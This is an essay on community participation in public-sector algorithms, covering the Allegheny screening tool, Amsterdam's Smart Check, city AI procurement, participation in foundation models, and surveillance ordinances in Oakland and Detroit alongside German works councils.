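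The county did reply to some critics outside the meetings. An earlier version of its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page links to its responses to the author Virginia Eubanks in 2018 and the Associated Press in 2022. Both responses focused on what the county considered inaccuracies.

### The people who could overrule the score

Hotline workers seem to have affected the tool's results more than anyone at the meetings did. Pandey and Saxena's *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* cites a 2022 study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in screen-in rates between Black and white children. Workers reduced this to 9% by considering a family's wider circumstances and allowing for the tool's limitations.

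The county's impact evaluation, by researchers at Stanford University, found that racial disparities in the opening of cases had fallen since the launch. This is compatible with Cheng's finding, because the Stanford team compared the periods before and after the launch, and staff used their own judgement in both. The county also changed other screening rules at the same time, so the tool may not account for the whole reduction.

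The workers had not designed the tool either, and one suggested that staff should have been able to contribute to its design. But they could recommend a different decision in any given case, and supervisors had the authority to make it. Parents had no such power, and they could not even dispute the score, because only the screener and the supervisor had access to it.

Workers can also overrule a score without objecting to the scoring system. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in a child-welfare system. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and seldom changed a decision to match the algorithm, but there was no evidence that they resisted it on principle. Families who oppose scoring therefore can't count on workers to oppose it for them. Workers who ignore a score because it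 is uninformative might follow a more informative one.

The tool was still in use in 2026, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. The county has also advised other places considering similar models.

### The legibility trap

Pandey and Saxena use Allegheny as one of three cases in a theory about why participation so often changes little. They describe a "legibility trap", in which an institution's record-keeping retains the input it can process and loses the input that would constrain it. They borrow the idea of legibility from the political scientist James Scott, who argued that states simplify the societies they govern in order to administer them.

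According to the theory, the trap occurs when an agency can account only for what it has recorded and chooses the categories for recording participation before anyone speaks, but the objections that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to use the system, don't fit those categories. A sincere official could therefore run a good meeting and still produce a record that omits the main objection, and better notes would not help if they used the same categories.

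Pandey and Saxena examined 22 documents, eight from Allegheny and seven each from police surveillance programmes in Detroit and Oakland. They read each document using five categories. They illustrate this with a passage from the county's 2019 answers, which begins "Community engagement has been a priority for the County throughout the project" and then mentions the six meetings.

| Category | What the researchers look for | What they found in the passage |
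|---|---|---|
| Voice representation | Whether the document quotes, paraphrases or counts community members, or leaves them out | The county speaks, and no family does |
| Input language | The words used for what people contributed | "Priority" and the number of meetings, which describe the process and not the views |
| Decision language | How the institution justifies its decisions | No justification in this passage |
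| Structural position | Where community views appear in the document | A prominent place, which makes engagement look central |
| Absence markers | What people said elsewhere that is missing here | The content of the meetings |

The method is good at showing how little information a confident sentence can contain, but less good at showing what the county heard and left out, because that requires an independent account of the meetings. Pandey and Saxena say that they included one community-produced document for each case, but their list for Allegheny has neither a community-produced document nor any minutes. In a records request titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Beryl Lipton asked the county for minutes of the six meetings.

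Pandey and Saxena base the objection about poverty on Brown and colleagues' workshops with families. That research was published in 2019, so it shows that some families held this view, but not that anyone told Allegheny County before the 2016 launch. If nobody did, the problem may be who was invited rather than what was recorded.

They also understate what the official documents contain. Their list of the county's "external stakeholders" covers only the people the consultants interviewed, so it leaves out the consumer groups that attended the meetings. And they do not discuss the question about socioeconomic disparities that the process evaluation recorded.

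### Could a record count against the theory?

Pandey and Saxena say they would be refuted by a case in which a well-designed participatory process, without any outside legal authority, made an institution accountable to a community for a public AI system already in use. They found no such case. But this tests whether participation works without legal power, which is a different claim from the one about records.

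A better test of the claim about records is whether official documents preserve demands not to use a system, and Amsterdam's do. The city's summary reports that the Participation Council wanted Smart Check stopped and gives all three reasons, including the lack of democratic control. In Rotterdam, too, five benefit recipients told a council committee in December 2021 how the welfare system had treated them. One, a Mrs Ceylan, said that both physical and digital checks "just need to stop". According to Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis, *The Digital Welfare State*, the full video is on the council's website.

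These records count against the strong form of the theory, which says that documents always leave out the most threatening objections. Pandey and Saxena could reply that an institution can also record an objection and treat it as one preference among many, which is how they interpret the Detroit council's response to opponents of facial recognition. But if omitted objections and recorded but ineffective ones both support the theory, the documents can hardly ever count against it.

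When a record was written may matter more than whether it exists. Amsterdam's summary describes the end of the project, when the city could safely admit that people had opposed it. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, still describes the pilot as under way, which suggests that officials wrote most of it in 2023. It doesn't mention the Participation Council, but it lists "proportionality" as an advantage of Smart Check, on the grounds that fewer people would face unnecessary investigations. The council had called the project disproportionate a year earlier because of the data it used on everyone. As the theory predicts, the city had turned an objection into a measure of the project's performance.

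Other documents from Allegheny County give mixed evidence about how it responded to objections. For a later project, the county held sessions with families who had used its prevention services. Its *Community Engagement* (2020) states that "all input was incorporated into the development process". That can be true only if nobody asked the county to abandon the project, or if the county did not count such a request as input. But the department's director, Erin Dalton, told a federal event in 2024 that simplifying a model had not addressed people's core concerns, which were whether the service would treat children with respect and provide things like nappies and meals. The organisers' official summary, GSA's *Open Government in Action* (2024), includes this account, although it came from the director and not from the families.

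The position of a comment in a document is weaker evidence. An appendix can contain a fuller account of people's views than a sentence on the first page, and neither shows whether those views had any effect. The county's *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026), a report on a newer service that also uses a predictive model, summarizes stakeholder meetings in an appendix. By Pandey and Saxena's method, this placement makes the community's views look peripheral.

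A fairer test would begin with recordings of meetings. Researchers could list every objection, separate those about settings from those about purpose, and check which ones appeared in the documents officials used to make the decision. If objections about purpose were as likely to appear as those about settings, the theory would be wrong. Pandey and Saxena recommend testing their method on more documents with additional coders, which would show how reliable it is but would not supply the missing recordings.

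### What changed and what did not

The effects of participation are easier to compare than the records. The comparison should include another Allegheny project, a tool that helps decide who gets priority for housing. The department's *Improving Prioritization of Housing Services* (2023) lists homeless people among those who contributed to the tool's development.

| System | What changed after people gave their views | What stayed the same |
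|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Fewer variables, no use of age, and more care with personal data | The aim of finding applications to investigate, and the decision to test it on real applicants |
| Family Screening Tool | The county reports some influence but doesn't link the meetings to a particular change | The aim of scoring families after a report, and the decision to launch |
| Housing tool | Quality checks on the data, and an alternative assessment based on people's own answers | The use of predictions to help set priorities |

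The changes that came from participation can matter a great deal to individuals. A homeless person with few official records might get a fairer assessment by answering questions, and an applicant in Amsterdam no longer got a higher risk score because of age.

But all the identifiable changes were to variables or safeguards. A set of undated slides, apparently from Allegheny County, lists "Commitment to Implement" and "Willingness to Modify" among the "non-negotiables" of its process for predictive models. The first may only mean that the county doesn't want to pay for research that nobody uses. Still, the two phrases together describe the outcome quite accurately, because objectors could get a model modified but could not prevent its use.

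Smart Check is the only one of the three systems that an institution abandoned, and it had failed the city's own test for bias. The case would be better evidence of the objectors' power if the city had considered the system fair and accurate but abandoned it because the people assessed did not want it.

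## Decisions taken before design begins

Amsterdam had been working on Smart Check for about two years when it first presented the project to the Participation Council. By then the city had decided to search welfare applications for errors. If institutions usually make their most important choices this early, people who join at the design stage arrive too late to gain much power. Supporters of participation can answer that people should join earlier, when the institution sets its budget or buys the software.

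### From budget to use

*Studying Up Public Sector AI* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024) describes a US city that bought an AI tool for rating the condition of its roads. A council member soon noticed that the scores steered investment towards some of the wealthiest neighbourhoods. When the city asked for an explanation, the company refused, calling the information "proprietary". Although the tool scores roads rather than people, its results affect the residents of poorer streets.

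This account starts after the city bought the road-rating tool. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva et al., 2024) covers the earlier steps, based on interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. The interviews show how such a tool typically gets from a budget problem to daily use, though this city's purchase may have differed in some details.

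The process often starts with a shortage of money. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *AI and Government Workers*, promoters present AI as a way to raise productivity and improve service, particularly when state and local governments have limited funds. A roads department that can't afford every repair needs some way to rank them, and ranking software may cost less than the repairs. But once managers treat the problem as one of ranking, they have set aside the bigger repair budget that some residents would prefer.

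Five of the seven cities could not develop AI themselves, so they had to buy it. In a full tender, a city publishes its requirements and companies submit bids. In one city, ten employees scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose their top three for a live demonstration. Cities usually checked software for security, ease of use and compatibility with their other systems. They did not typically ask whether it measured what it was supposed to, because buyers of ordinary software assume that it does.

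Next, the city and the company sign a contract that sets the price, the duration and what each side owes the other. Cities had to sign before they could use the AI, so they committed without knowing how it would behave. They often didn't renegotiate, and once problems appeared, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city, struggling to reach its supplier, found that the contract allowed it only five phone calls for support. The city with the road tool also learned how much the contract's wording mattered only after the company had refused to explain the scores.

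The next decisions concern how to configure the tool. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) cites research showing that automation moves discretion from public officials to developers, which can exclude people without technical knowledge from important decisions. When a city buys a product, the company has usually already chosen the training data and the prediction target.

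| Step | Who mainly decides | What becomes hard to change |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Managers and elected officials | The problem to solve, and whether to spend the money on software |
| Tender | Staff who write the requirements and score the bids | The kind of product, and the standards it has to meet |
| Contract | City lawyers, purchasing staff and the company | The price, the period, and the city's right to information and repairs |
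| Configuration | Mostly the company's developers | What the tool predicts, and from which data |
| Use | The department, and the company through updates | Working routines that depend on the tool |

These decisions can in principle be reversed. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the product's AI notetaker. But employees elsewhere struggled to switch off AI features that companies had added to software their city needed. Changing course gets harder at each step, and the people a system assesses usually hear about it near the end, if at all.

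### What binds the agency

To learn how much freedom the buyers and builders have, Kawakami and colleagues contacted 19 US agencies that had used or considered AI in areas such as child welfare. Three took part. The researchers interviewed 16 people: six agency leaders, six research and development workers, two leaders of front-line teams and two front-line workers. In each 90-minute session, they also asked participants to imagine how the agency should make these decisions in future.

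The participants felt pressure from both companies and federal guidelines. Staff who bought AI said that if they insisted on a strict contract, the company could sell to somebody else. One leader had heard from companies "point blank that it is not profitable to be ethical". Federal guidelines recommended roles, such as an algorithm auditor, that the city did not have.

The courts were another worry. Some agencies' lawyers advised against building new decision tools because the scores could become evidence in a lawsuit against the agency. A front-line worker feared that a lawyer would use a reassuring score to argue for sending children home while the family was still violent. One leader avoided lawyers altogether, complaining that they considered only the risks, not the benefit to families.

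These constraints are real, but agency leaders also have a reason to emphasise them, since the constraints make them look less responsible for the result. A story told by one manager suggests that a leader could still do a great deal. An agency had built a tool to score reports of child maltreatment. A director wondered how it would have judged the director's own family and opposed it, and the agency never deployed it. The director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had once been called into child services. The manager thought the director was mistaken, because the tool would probably have rated the family as very low risk.

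This case suggests that not everything important happens before design. The agency had finished the tool, and its director could still stop it. The director had experience of being assessed. Many parents who attend workshops have that experience too, but they don't have the power that came with the director's job.

Most of the agencies' staff were not used to sharing such decisions with outsiders. A research and development worker said that letting communities drive some decisions about predictive models "still feels a little foreign", and that government lacked good mechanisms for it. Others did not know whom to approach, how to pay people or how to hold a discussion that people without technical training could follow. They had begun to talk about meeting in the evenings and at weekends.

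One of the agencies had already gone further by getting feedback on the ethics of its tools from an outside research committee that included parent advocates and people who had been in foster care. Other agencies could presumably set up a similar committee. This is still consultation, though, and more meetings would not address a complaint from inside one agency that its tools were aimed at outcomes the agency cared about, not those that mattered to the people it served.

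### Purchases that bypass the tender

A tender at least gives somebody a chance to object, but many AI tools never go through one. Cities let employees make small purchases at their own discretion with a government payment card, on the assumption that cheap things carry little risk. That assumption may hold for pencils, but a free chatbot can affect a family as much as an expensive one. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research on government workers using general-purpose tools like ChatGPT in child-welfare cases.

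Donations can avoid scrutiny in the same way. The software company Palantir gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often accepting the existing terms. Or a supplier can add AI to a product the city already uses, so the city gets it without a new purchase.

Rules differed widely between the seven cities. In one, the technology department often learned about cheaper purchases only after other departments had made them. Another centrally reviewed everything involving a company, including donations. Johnson and colleagues conclude that governments acquire most AI without a formal tender. They didn't count purchases, so this is an informed impression, and large cities are over-represented in their sample. But if it is roughly right, claimants with a seat on the tender panel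 would not get to review many of the tools that affect them.

### What companies do

If the supplier has made many of the decisions, people could try to influence the supplier. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official advice on involving stakeholders with what companies do, drawing on 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 people who work on AI and interviews with ten of them.

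Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving stakeholders to rebalance decision-making power. Only 11% of the practitioners gave a similar reason. More common reasons were to understand stakeholders' needs (58%) or concerns (52%), or to make the product easier to use (48%). While 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, only 11% had involved such people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% had involved the public. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it.

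The most common methods of participation were testing a prototype (42%) and testing usability (41%), which usually happen after the company has decided what the product is for. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective together with its users or the people it affected. Nearly all said that their own management or the customer's management had imposed the objective, and only three had asked outsiders whether it was worth pursuing.

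Agency staff say that companies control the tool, while developers say that their managers, or sometimes the customer's managers, set its purpose. Both can be true, since a welfare office may ask for a fraud detector and let the company define what counts as a sign of fraud. If a claimant then objects, the office and the company can each say that the other decided.

The survey probably overstates how much companies involve people, because Kallina and colleagues mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting participants, which would attract those who cared about it. Most participants were men and based in the UK, and not all the products were for governments. A more hopeful result is that the 28% who involved stakeholders to meet legal requirements ranked this their second most important reason, so a legal duty might change companies' behaviour more than further guidance would.

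Kallina and colleagues' survey shows a pattern similar to the one *Going public* found in commercial AI laboratories, but across a much wider range of companies. *Going public* drew on 12 interviews held between September 2022 and January 2023. The main change since then is that leading laboratories have openly asked the public for input on their models. Anthropic, for example, asked about 1,000 US adults to vote on principles for its model's behaviour and to suggest their own. It kept the principles with broad agreement and dropped the more divisive ones. This made the public more visible, but the company still decided how to use what people said.

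Participation can start early. In Mushkani's catalogue, which left out projects that gave people no influence, people helped define the problem more often than they helped build or train the model.

### One model for thousands of institutions

General-purpose models make participatory design harder. A company trains such a model on a very large dataset, and other organisations then adapt it to their own tasks. The same model might summarise patients' visits at a clinic and sort benefit claims at a welfare office. The office's claimants are a tiny share of the people the model affects, and the company may not know that the office uses it.

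*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) reviews how outsiders contribute to foundation models. Paid workers compare pairs of answers, and the developers train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. Members of the public help write rules for the model's behaviour. Outside experts try to provoke harmful answers (red teaming). Some projects also ask people in a particular field, such as maternal health, what worries them. In nearly all of these cases, the developer decides what to do with the results.

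Suresh and colleagues call this limit a "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it. Companies have little incentive to share control, especially if they aren't liable for what others do with their models. Participation also works best when people can discuss a situation they know. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of an AI tutor in her own classroom, but much less about whether a model should value respect above clarity everywhere in the world. Public ownership of the model might remove the incentive problem, but participants would still have to judge situations they don't know.

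They therefore propose adding participation closer to where people use the model. In their terms, borrowed from carpentry, the "foundation" is the general-purpose model and the "surface" is a particular use, such as a hospital's transcription tool. Between them is a "subfloor", which holds data, tests and rules for a whole field. A non-profit, a union or a local government could own it.

In one medical example, patient organisations collect recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared transcription model, and test it for the errors that would hurt their members most. Each hospital's patients and staff then decide whether they want the tool at all. This way, no hospital has to gather all the data itself, and patients have a concrete tool to discuss. In another example, a journalists' union negotiates payment for the articles that companies use to train models,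 because individual writers have too little leverage to do so alone.

Welfare offices could have a similar layer. A national claimants' association might maintain a set of difficult cases, such as people with irregular hours or shared custody, and publish how each product handles them. But an office could ignore the results unless a law or a contract required the product to pass.

The examples are hypothetical, and Suresh and colleagues acknowledge several problems. It is unclear who would be responsible when a fault in the general model causes harm through a tool built on it. A body representing a very large field could become as remote as the company. Powerful firms could also use it for participation-washing. The work would still fall partly on people who have little time.

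The proposal has come closest to a trial in journalism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study on co-designing a participatory language model for journalists, and three of the study's five authors had also worked on the original proposal. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, quotes a call for models "owned and led by journalists". *Editorial Alignment* (2026) applies a participatory approach to editors' expertise. Journalists and editors would use the model as professionals, so this work provides little evidence on whether a sector-wide body could protect people whom a model assesses.

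A project in Montréal tested a version of the idea based on place instead of profession. *The urban right to AI* describes how 30 community organisations took part over two years. They helped turn 634 concepts into six criteria for good public spaces, and participants compared 37,710 pairs of images. The researchers used these choices to adjust Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image generator. In a later workshop, residents preferred the adjusted model's images in 700 of 2,100 judgements, preferred the original's in 300, and were neutral in the other 1,100.

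This shows that local people can change how a general-purpose model behaves, at least modestly. The researchers did not need the maker's permission, because anyone can download Stable Diffusion XL and modify it. With a closed model, they could have made only the adjustments the company allowed. The stakes were also much lower in generating pictures of parks than in welfare decisions, which can take away someone's income.

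### Moving participation into the purchase

Participation looks promising in tenders and contracts, because a company that wants a sale has a reason to listen. Some cities have already used this leverage. One required a review of every AI purchase, and its IT director refused to buy a product when the company said that basic information about the model's performance was proprietary. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards.

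The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, has written a questionnaire for suppliers and a set of contract terms. The terms require a company to plan for failures, fix them, and let the city monitor and audit the system. The terms would have helped the city with the road tool. But suppliers often refused to complete the questionnaire, and a small city may not be able to insist.

Some cities also require the elected council to approve every purchasing contract, which gives residents a chance to object publicly, and surveillance ordinances add community oversight for some technologies. In these examples, however, officials or politicians make the decision. Johnson and colleagues call for more research on how the public could dispute a system before a city acquires it, which suggests that there are few established models.

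Adding claimants to a tender panel would be simple, but it might not give them much influence. Suppose ten employees each score company A one point higher than company B, and the city adds two claimants and averages the scores. The claimants would each have to score B more than five points higher than A to change the result. They could have more influence by helping to write the criteria, for instance by requiring bidders to report error rates for people with disabilities. But a tender is a process for choosing which product to buy. People who want no product would have to take part before the city issued the tender, or the panel would need the power to reject every bid.

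Another weakness of contracts is that normally only the parties can enforce them, so a city could promise claimants an audit clause and later decide not to use it. Claimants would need their own right to demand the audit. *The urban right to AI* also proposes clauses requiring a city to reapprove a system after certain changes or let it expire. This would give people a second chance to question the original decision, but the proposal has not yet been tested with a supplier in a strong bargaining position.

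The best time to involve people may be during a review before any purchase, covering free tools as well as expensive ones. One of the seven cities already reviewed donations this way, though only employees took part. If claimants had a binding vote in such a review, they could reject a system when the city could most easily drop it, before signing a contract or reorganising its work around it.

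## Whether legal rights to be heard hold in practice

A few laws already require a hearing before a city or an employer can use certain technology. Oakland and Detroit need approval from their elected councils to use surveillance tools, and residents can object before the councils vote. In Germany, works councils, which employees elect, have a say over software that can monitor staff. The European Union and the US federal government have weaker rules about consulting people.

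| Law | Who has the right | What triggers it | Can they block the system? | Who pays for expertise? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland's surveillance ordinance | A volunteer commission that advises the council | A department wants surveillance technology | The council can, the commission can't | The city, which provides very little | Anyone can sue |
| Detroit's surveillance ordinance | Residents, who can read a report and comment | A department wants surveillance technology | The council can, residents can't | No provision for residents | Staff face discipline, and any other remedy is uncertain |
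| Germany's Works Constitution Act | The works council | Technology that can monitor employees | Yes, until the two sides agree or a conciliation committee decides | The employer | A court can order the employer to stop |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Platform workers' representatives | New or substantially changed automated management | No | The platform, if it has more than 250 workers in the country | Penalties under national law |
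| EU AI Act's impact assessment | Nobody outside the institution | First use of certain high-risk systems | No | No provision for the people affected | National regulators enforce it |
| US federal guidance | Nobody, though agencies should seek feedback | AI with serious effects on people | No | No provision for the people affected | The agency stops using the AI or grants itself a waiver |

### Oakland's advisory commission

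Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a dispute over a planned surveillance hub, which would have combined licence plate scans, gunshot detectors, facial recognition and more than 700 cameras. After residents and civil liberties groups objected, the council restricted the hub to the port and the airport. In January 2016 it created the commission as a permanent body with nine members. Under the city's surveillance ordinance, the council can approve a tool only after considering the commission's recommendation and deciding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs.

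The commission soon changed how the police worked. The Oaklandside's *Lauded as a national model* (2021) describes the commission's second meeting, where the police explained in public for the first time how they used cell-site simulators, devices that imitate a phone mast to locate phones. They had been using them for ten years. The commission drafted a policy requiring warrants and yearly reports, and the council adopted it. The commission also investigated how Oakland's police had helped with a federal immigration raid in 2017, and uncovered a little-known agreement with the immigration agency. The council later ended the agreement.

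The commission had more trouble with licence plate readers, cameras on 35 police vehicles that scanned the plates of passing cars and stored the results. Brian Hofer, who chaired the commission, began asking in 2019 for records of how the police used this data. The police told him to file a public records request, as any resident could, and never gave him everything he asked for.

In February 2021 the commission recommended suspending the readers for two years. A council committee instead told the police to produce the missing documents. That August the police submitted reports for 2019 and 2020 and admitted that they had done no audits for the previous three years. According to Hofer, the reports showed for the first time that the FBI had unrestricted access to the scans. The police also acknowledged keeping data for two years, although their policy set a limit of six months.

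The duty to report was therefore useful, since it brought out facts that the police had not volunteered. But the commissioners had no lawyer or investigator, and the one city official assigned to them also had other work, whereas Seattle had three full-time employees working only on its surveillance ordinance. Most of Oakland's commissioners knew about privacy or technology from their jobs, so they were better prepared than a typical panel of benefit claimants would be. They still couldn't check what the police told them, and two asked Hofer whether they should resign in protest.

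Joe DeVries, the city's chief privacy officer, blamed missteps and misunderstandings, and did not think departments were trying to thwart the commission. He may have been right, but the commission still lacked the records.

### Six years of enforcement

Oakland's ordinance lets anyone sue the city. Hofer did so in September 2021, as an individual and as head of the non-profit Secure Justice.

While the case was pending, the commission and the police agreed on new rules for the readers, according to the City of Oakland's *Council President Pro Tempore Sheng Thao Announces Agreement* (2022). The council approved the policy the commission had recommended. Oakland City Council's *Resolution No. 89450 C.M.S* (2022) also recommended that the police upgrade to software from a supplier that would comply with the ordinance. The lawsuit probably added some pressure, but the police also had their own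 reason to compromise because they wanted to keep the readers.

The case ended in early 2024 with a settlement in which the police agreed to follow their own rules, according to Briefly's *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data*. In November 2025 Secure Justice sued again, accusing the city of breaking that settlement. Davis Vanguard's *Secure Justice Sues Oakland over Alleged Misuse of License Plate Readers* (2025) reports that the group wants the court to stop the city from using the readers at all, and that it alleges the police misled the council by saying that only one company could supply gunshot detection. These are one side's claims, but six years after Hofer's first request, the dispute was still about whether the police would follow rules they already had.

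Two of the nine seats on the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission were vacant in September 2025, according to the commission's papers (2025). Two more members then resigned during a dispute over Flock Safety, which sells licence plate cameras. The commission had advised against buying an upgraded set. Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company* reports that a council committee split 2–2 on the contract, which seemed to end the matter.

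In December 2025 the full council voted seven to one to approve a $2.25 million contract for nearly 300 cameras. According to Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), the contract had not been executed eight months later. The delay can't be attributed to the commission without evidence of what caused it.

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission continues to review yearly reports, though sometimes slowly. A police report on a records-search tool covered 2024, was dated May 2025, and was among the papers for the commission's November meeting (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2025). The commission still only advises the council, and its *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists a vote on whether to recommend that the council adopt, modify or reject a policy.

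### Facial recognition in Detroit

Detroit's police contracted for facial recognition in 2017, apparently with the city council's approval, although *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* treats the purchase as made without it. Hicks and White's *Policy Recommendations for Facial Recognition* (2019), a memo by staff of the city's police oversight board, states that the council approved the contract. WWJ's *Detroit council OKs contract for controversial facial recognition software* reports the same and puts the price at $1 million.

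The correction shows that elected representatives did vote, and that the problem was that the rules for using the technology came much later. The police sent the oversight board a first draft policy only in January 2019. They withdrew it in June for "technical refinements" and returned in August with a version that left out live video. By September 2019 they had used the system for almost two years, and the board's staff were still recommending basic limits, such as a ban on using it for immigration enforcement.

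Opponents got a long hearing in September 2020, when the Detroit City Council considered a contract to upgrade and maintain the city's facial recognition technology. Of the 32 people who spoke, the overwhelming majority opposed it. Tawana Petty, a local activist, told the council that the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councillor James Tate answered that victims of crime wanted every available tool. The council approved the spending six to three, according to the Washington Examiner's *Detroit City Council greenlights $200,000 facial recognition contract*.

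Tate's argument was legitimate for an elected politician, since crime victims may not come to meetings either. But the objectors could not make the council respond to the charge of bias. BridgeDetroit (2023) reported that, by late 2023, there were six known US cases in which facial recognition had led to a false accusation, and three of them involved Detroit's police.

### The 2021 ordinance and its exceptions

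Detroit's council passed a surveillance law in May 2021. The City of Detroit's *Ordinance No. 2021-17* (2021) requires a department to report a surveillance tool's purpose, cost, data collection and effects on civil rights, and to post the report online at least 14 days before any required hearing. The council can approve the tool only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that civil rights are safe and that no group will bear a disproportionate burden.

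The ordinance covers free acquisitions as well as purchases, so a gift like the one Palantir made to New Orleans would need a vote. It also covers predictive policing software. It probably would not cover a welfare office's scoring model, because it is about surveillance and exempts databases that contain no surveillance data.

Departments can skip the procedure in "exigent circumstances", which the ordinance does not define. Petty at first supported the law but turned against it, partly because of this exception. In BridgeDetroit's *Detroiters get oversight of surveillance technology, but is it enough?*, she objected that the police would define the term and the council would approve its use in closed session. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* repeats the objection.

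The law's text is somewhat stricter than that. A department must stop after 30 days or when the emergency ends, whichever comes first. Any extension lasts at most another 30 days and needs the council's consent. The police also need the oversight board's consent. The department must report to the council within 45 days of the emergency's end, and the closed session is only for the council's follow-up questions. Petty's worry about repeated extensions is still reasonable, because the law doesn't limit their number.

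Routine failures seem to have done more damage than the emergency clause. In late 2023 BridgeDetroit could find none of the required yearly reports online, and the police's most recent annual report dated from 2019. City lawyers argued that tools the police already had in 2021, which included most of the important ones, were exempt. The council approved fingerprint scanners without a report, with one member voting against.

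Publishing a report did not guarantee an informed debate either. When the police wanted more licence plate readers, they voluntarily posted a report explaining that the cameras could not enforce traffic law, but nearly every resident who spoke in favour of the $5 million contract believed that the cameras would reduce speeding.

### A breach without a clear remedy

The law's first big test concerned ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. Detroit had used it in parts of two police precincts since 2020. In 2022 the police wanted to extend their existing contract and sign a second one, worth $7 million, to cover more of the city.

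The council began discussing the contracts in June. Its president asked for the required report on 12 September, and the police chief supplied it two days later, but nobody posted it online until 28 September, the day after the council approved the extension. The council approved the expansion on 11 October. Residents therefore had no official report to read for most of the meetings at which they could comment.

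A group of residents and a local non-profit sued. The city's lawyer argued that the council could show "complete disregard" for the ordinance and still approve a contract, according to BridgeDetroit. The trial judge rejected the idea that the city could judge its own compliance, but found in 2023 that it had done enough.

In October 2025 the Michigan Court of Appeals reversed part of that ruling. Swartzle (2025) wrote for the majority in *Eagan v City of Detroit* that the city had repeatedly broken the 14-day rule. The residents could sue because some of them lived where the microphones were, which gave them a stake that other Detroiters lacked. One judge's dissent (Michigan Court of Appeals, 2025) addresses whether private citizens could bring such a case at all. The majority also held that an old tool is exempt only if the council had previously approved it under the ordinance, which closed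 much of the gap for older technology.

But the court did not cancel the contracts. The only consequence the ordinance mentions is discipline for employees who break it, and the majority thought it "not at all clear" that any remedy existed. It noted that the police had held meaningful public meetings, and it sent the question of relief back to the trial court.

The residents had pointed to older Michigan cases in which courts struck down contracts because a city broke its rules on competitive bidding. John Philo, a lawyer on their side, told BridgeDetroit (2025) that the law has a double standard, since a city risks losing a contract if it mistreats bidders but not if it ignores oversight by citizens. The court's hesitation may have been legally sound, given how the council wrote the ordinance. The council could fix the problem by stating in the ordinance that a contract is void if the report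 was late. Civil liberties lawyers were already asking for stronger enforcement in 2023.

On 30 June 2026, the day the expansion contract was due to expire, the council voted 5–4 to extend ShotSpotter until March 2027 for $2 million, as Axios reported in *Detroit City Chatter* (2026). Dozens of people spoke on both sides. Tate, by then the council's president, voted against. In 2023 he had asked the police how many arrests and recovered guns the system had produced, and a month later he still had no answer. That may not be why he voted against the extension. But the contract would have ended if one supporter had voted no, so the police had a much stronger reason to satisfy a councillor than to satisfy a resident.

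### German works councils

Employees in Germany have a stronger right. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer that wants to introduce technology capable of monitoring staff must first reach an agreement with the works council, if employees have elected one. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and the employer pays for it. Since 2021 the law has also presumed that a works council needs an outside expert when it has to assess AI, so the council no longer has to prove the need before the employer pays for one.

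Unlike Oakland's commissioners, works councillors can be voted out by the people the software would monitor. They can also delay a system without persuading a politician. This is partnership on Arnstein's ladder. The conciliation committee can still impose terms that the works council dislikes, so the council does not have a permanent veto.

The right also depends on what counts as monitoring. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The employer couldn't see what staff did in those accounts, so it couldn't use the tool to monitor them. A system could therefore change people's jobs a great deal without triggering this right.

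In *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022), the economists Simon Jäger, Shakked Noy and Benjamin Schoefer reviewed research on works councils and employees' seats on company boards. They found that these rights had zero or small positive effects on workers and companies. Their explanations include that the laws give workers little authority and that countries with these laws already had a lot of informal cooperation at work.

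This research suggests that workers' rights don't ruin companies. It provides much less evidence about algorithms, because it mostly measured outcomes such as wages, productivity and job security, not what employers' software records or how employers use it. The right over monitoring technology is also stronger than many of the other rights in the review, so an average across all of them could hide its effect.

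If the law doesn't provide this right, a union can try to bargain for it. In an opinion piece published by CAUT, which represents Canadian university teachers, Hannah Johnston of York University urges unions to negotiate "ongoing consultation and co-governance rights" over technology at work. At a college like Centennial, such an agreement could protect professors and advisers from monitoring, but students would not be parties to it.

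### Duties to consult in Europe and Washington

The EU's Platform Work Directive applies to companies that manage work through an app, such as food-delivery firms. They must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing or substantially changing automated monitoring or decision-making. Larger platforms must pay for an expert to help the representatives. After the consultation, the company can decide as it likes, as employers could under the Scandinavian data agreements. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it has no track record yet.

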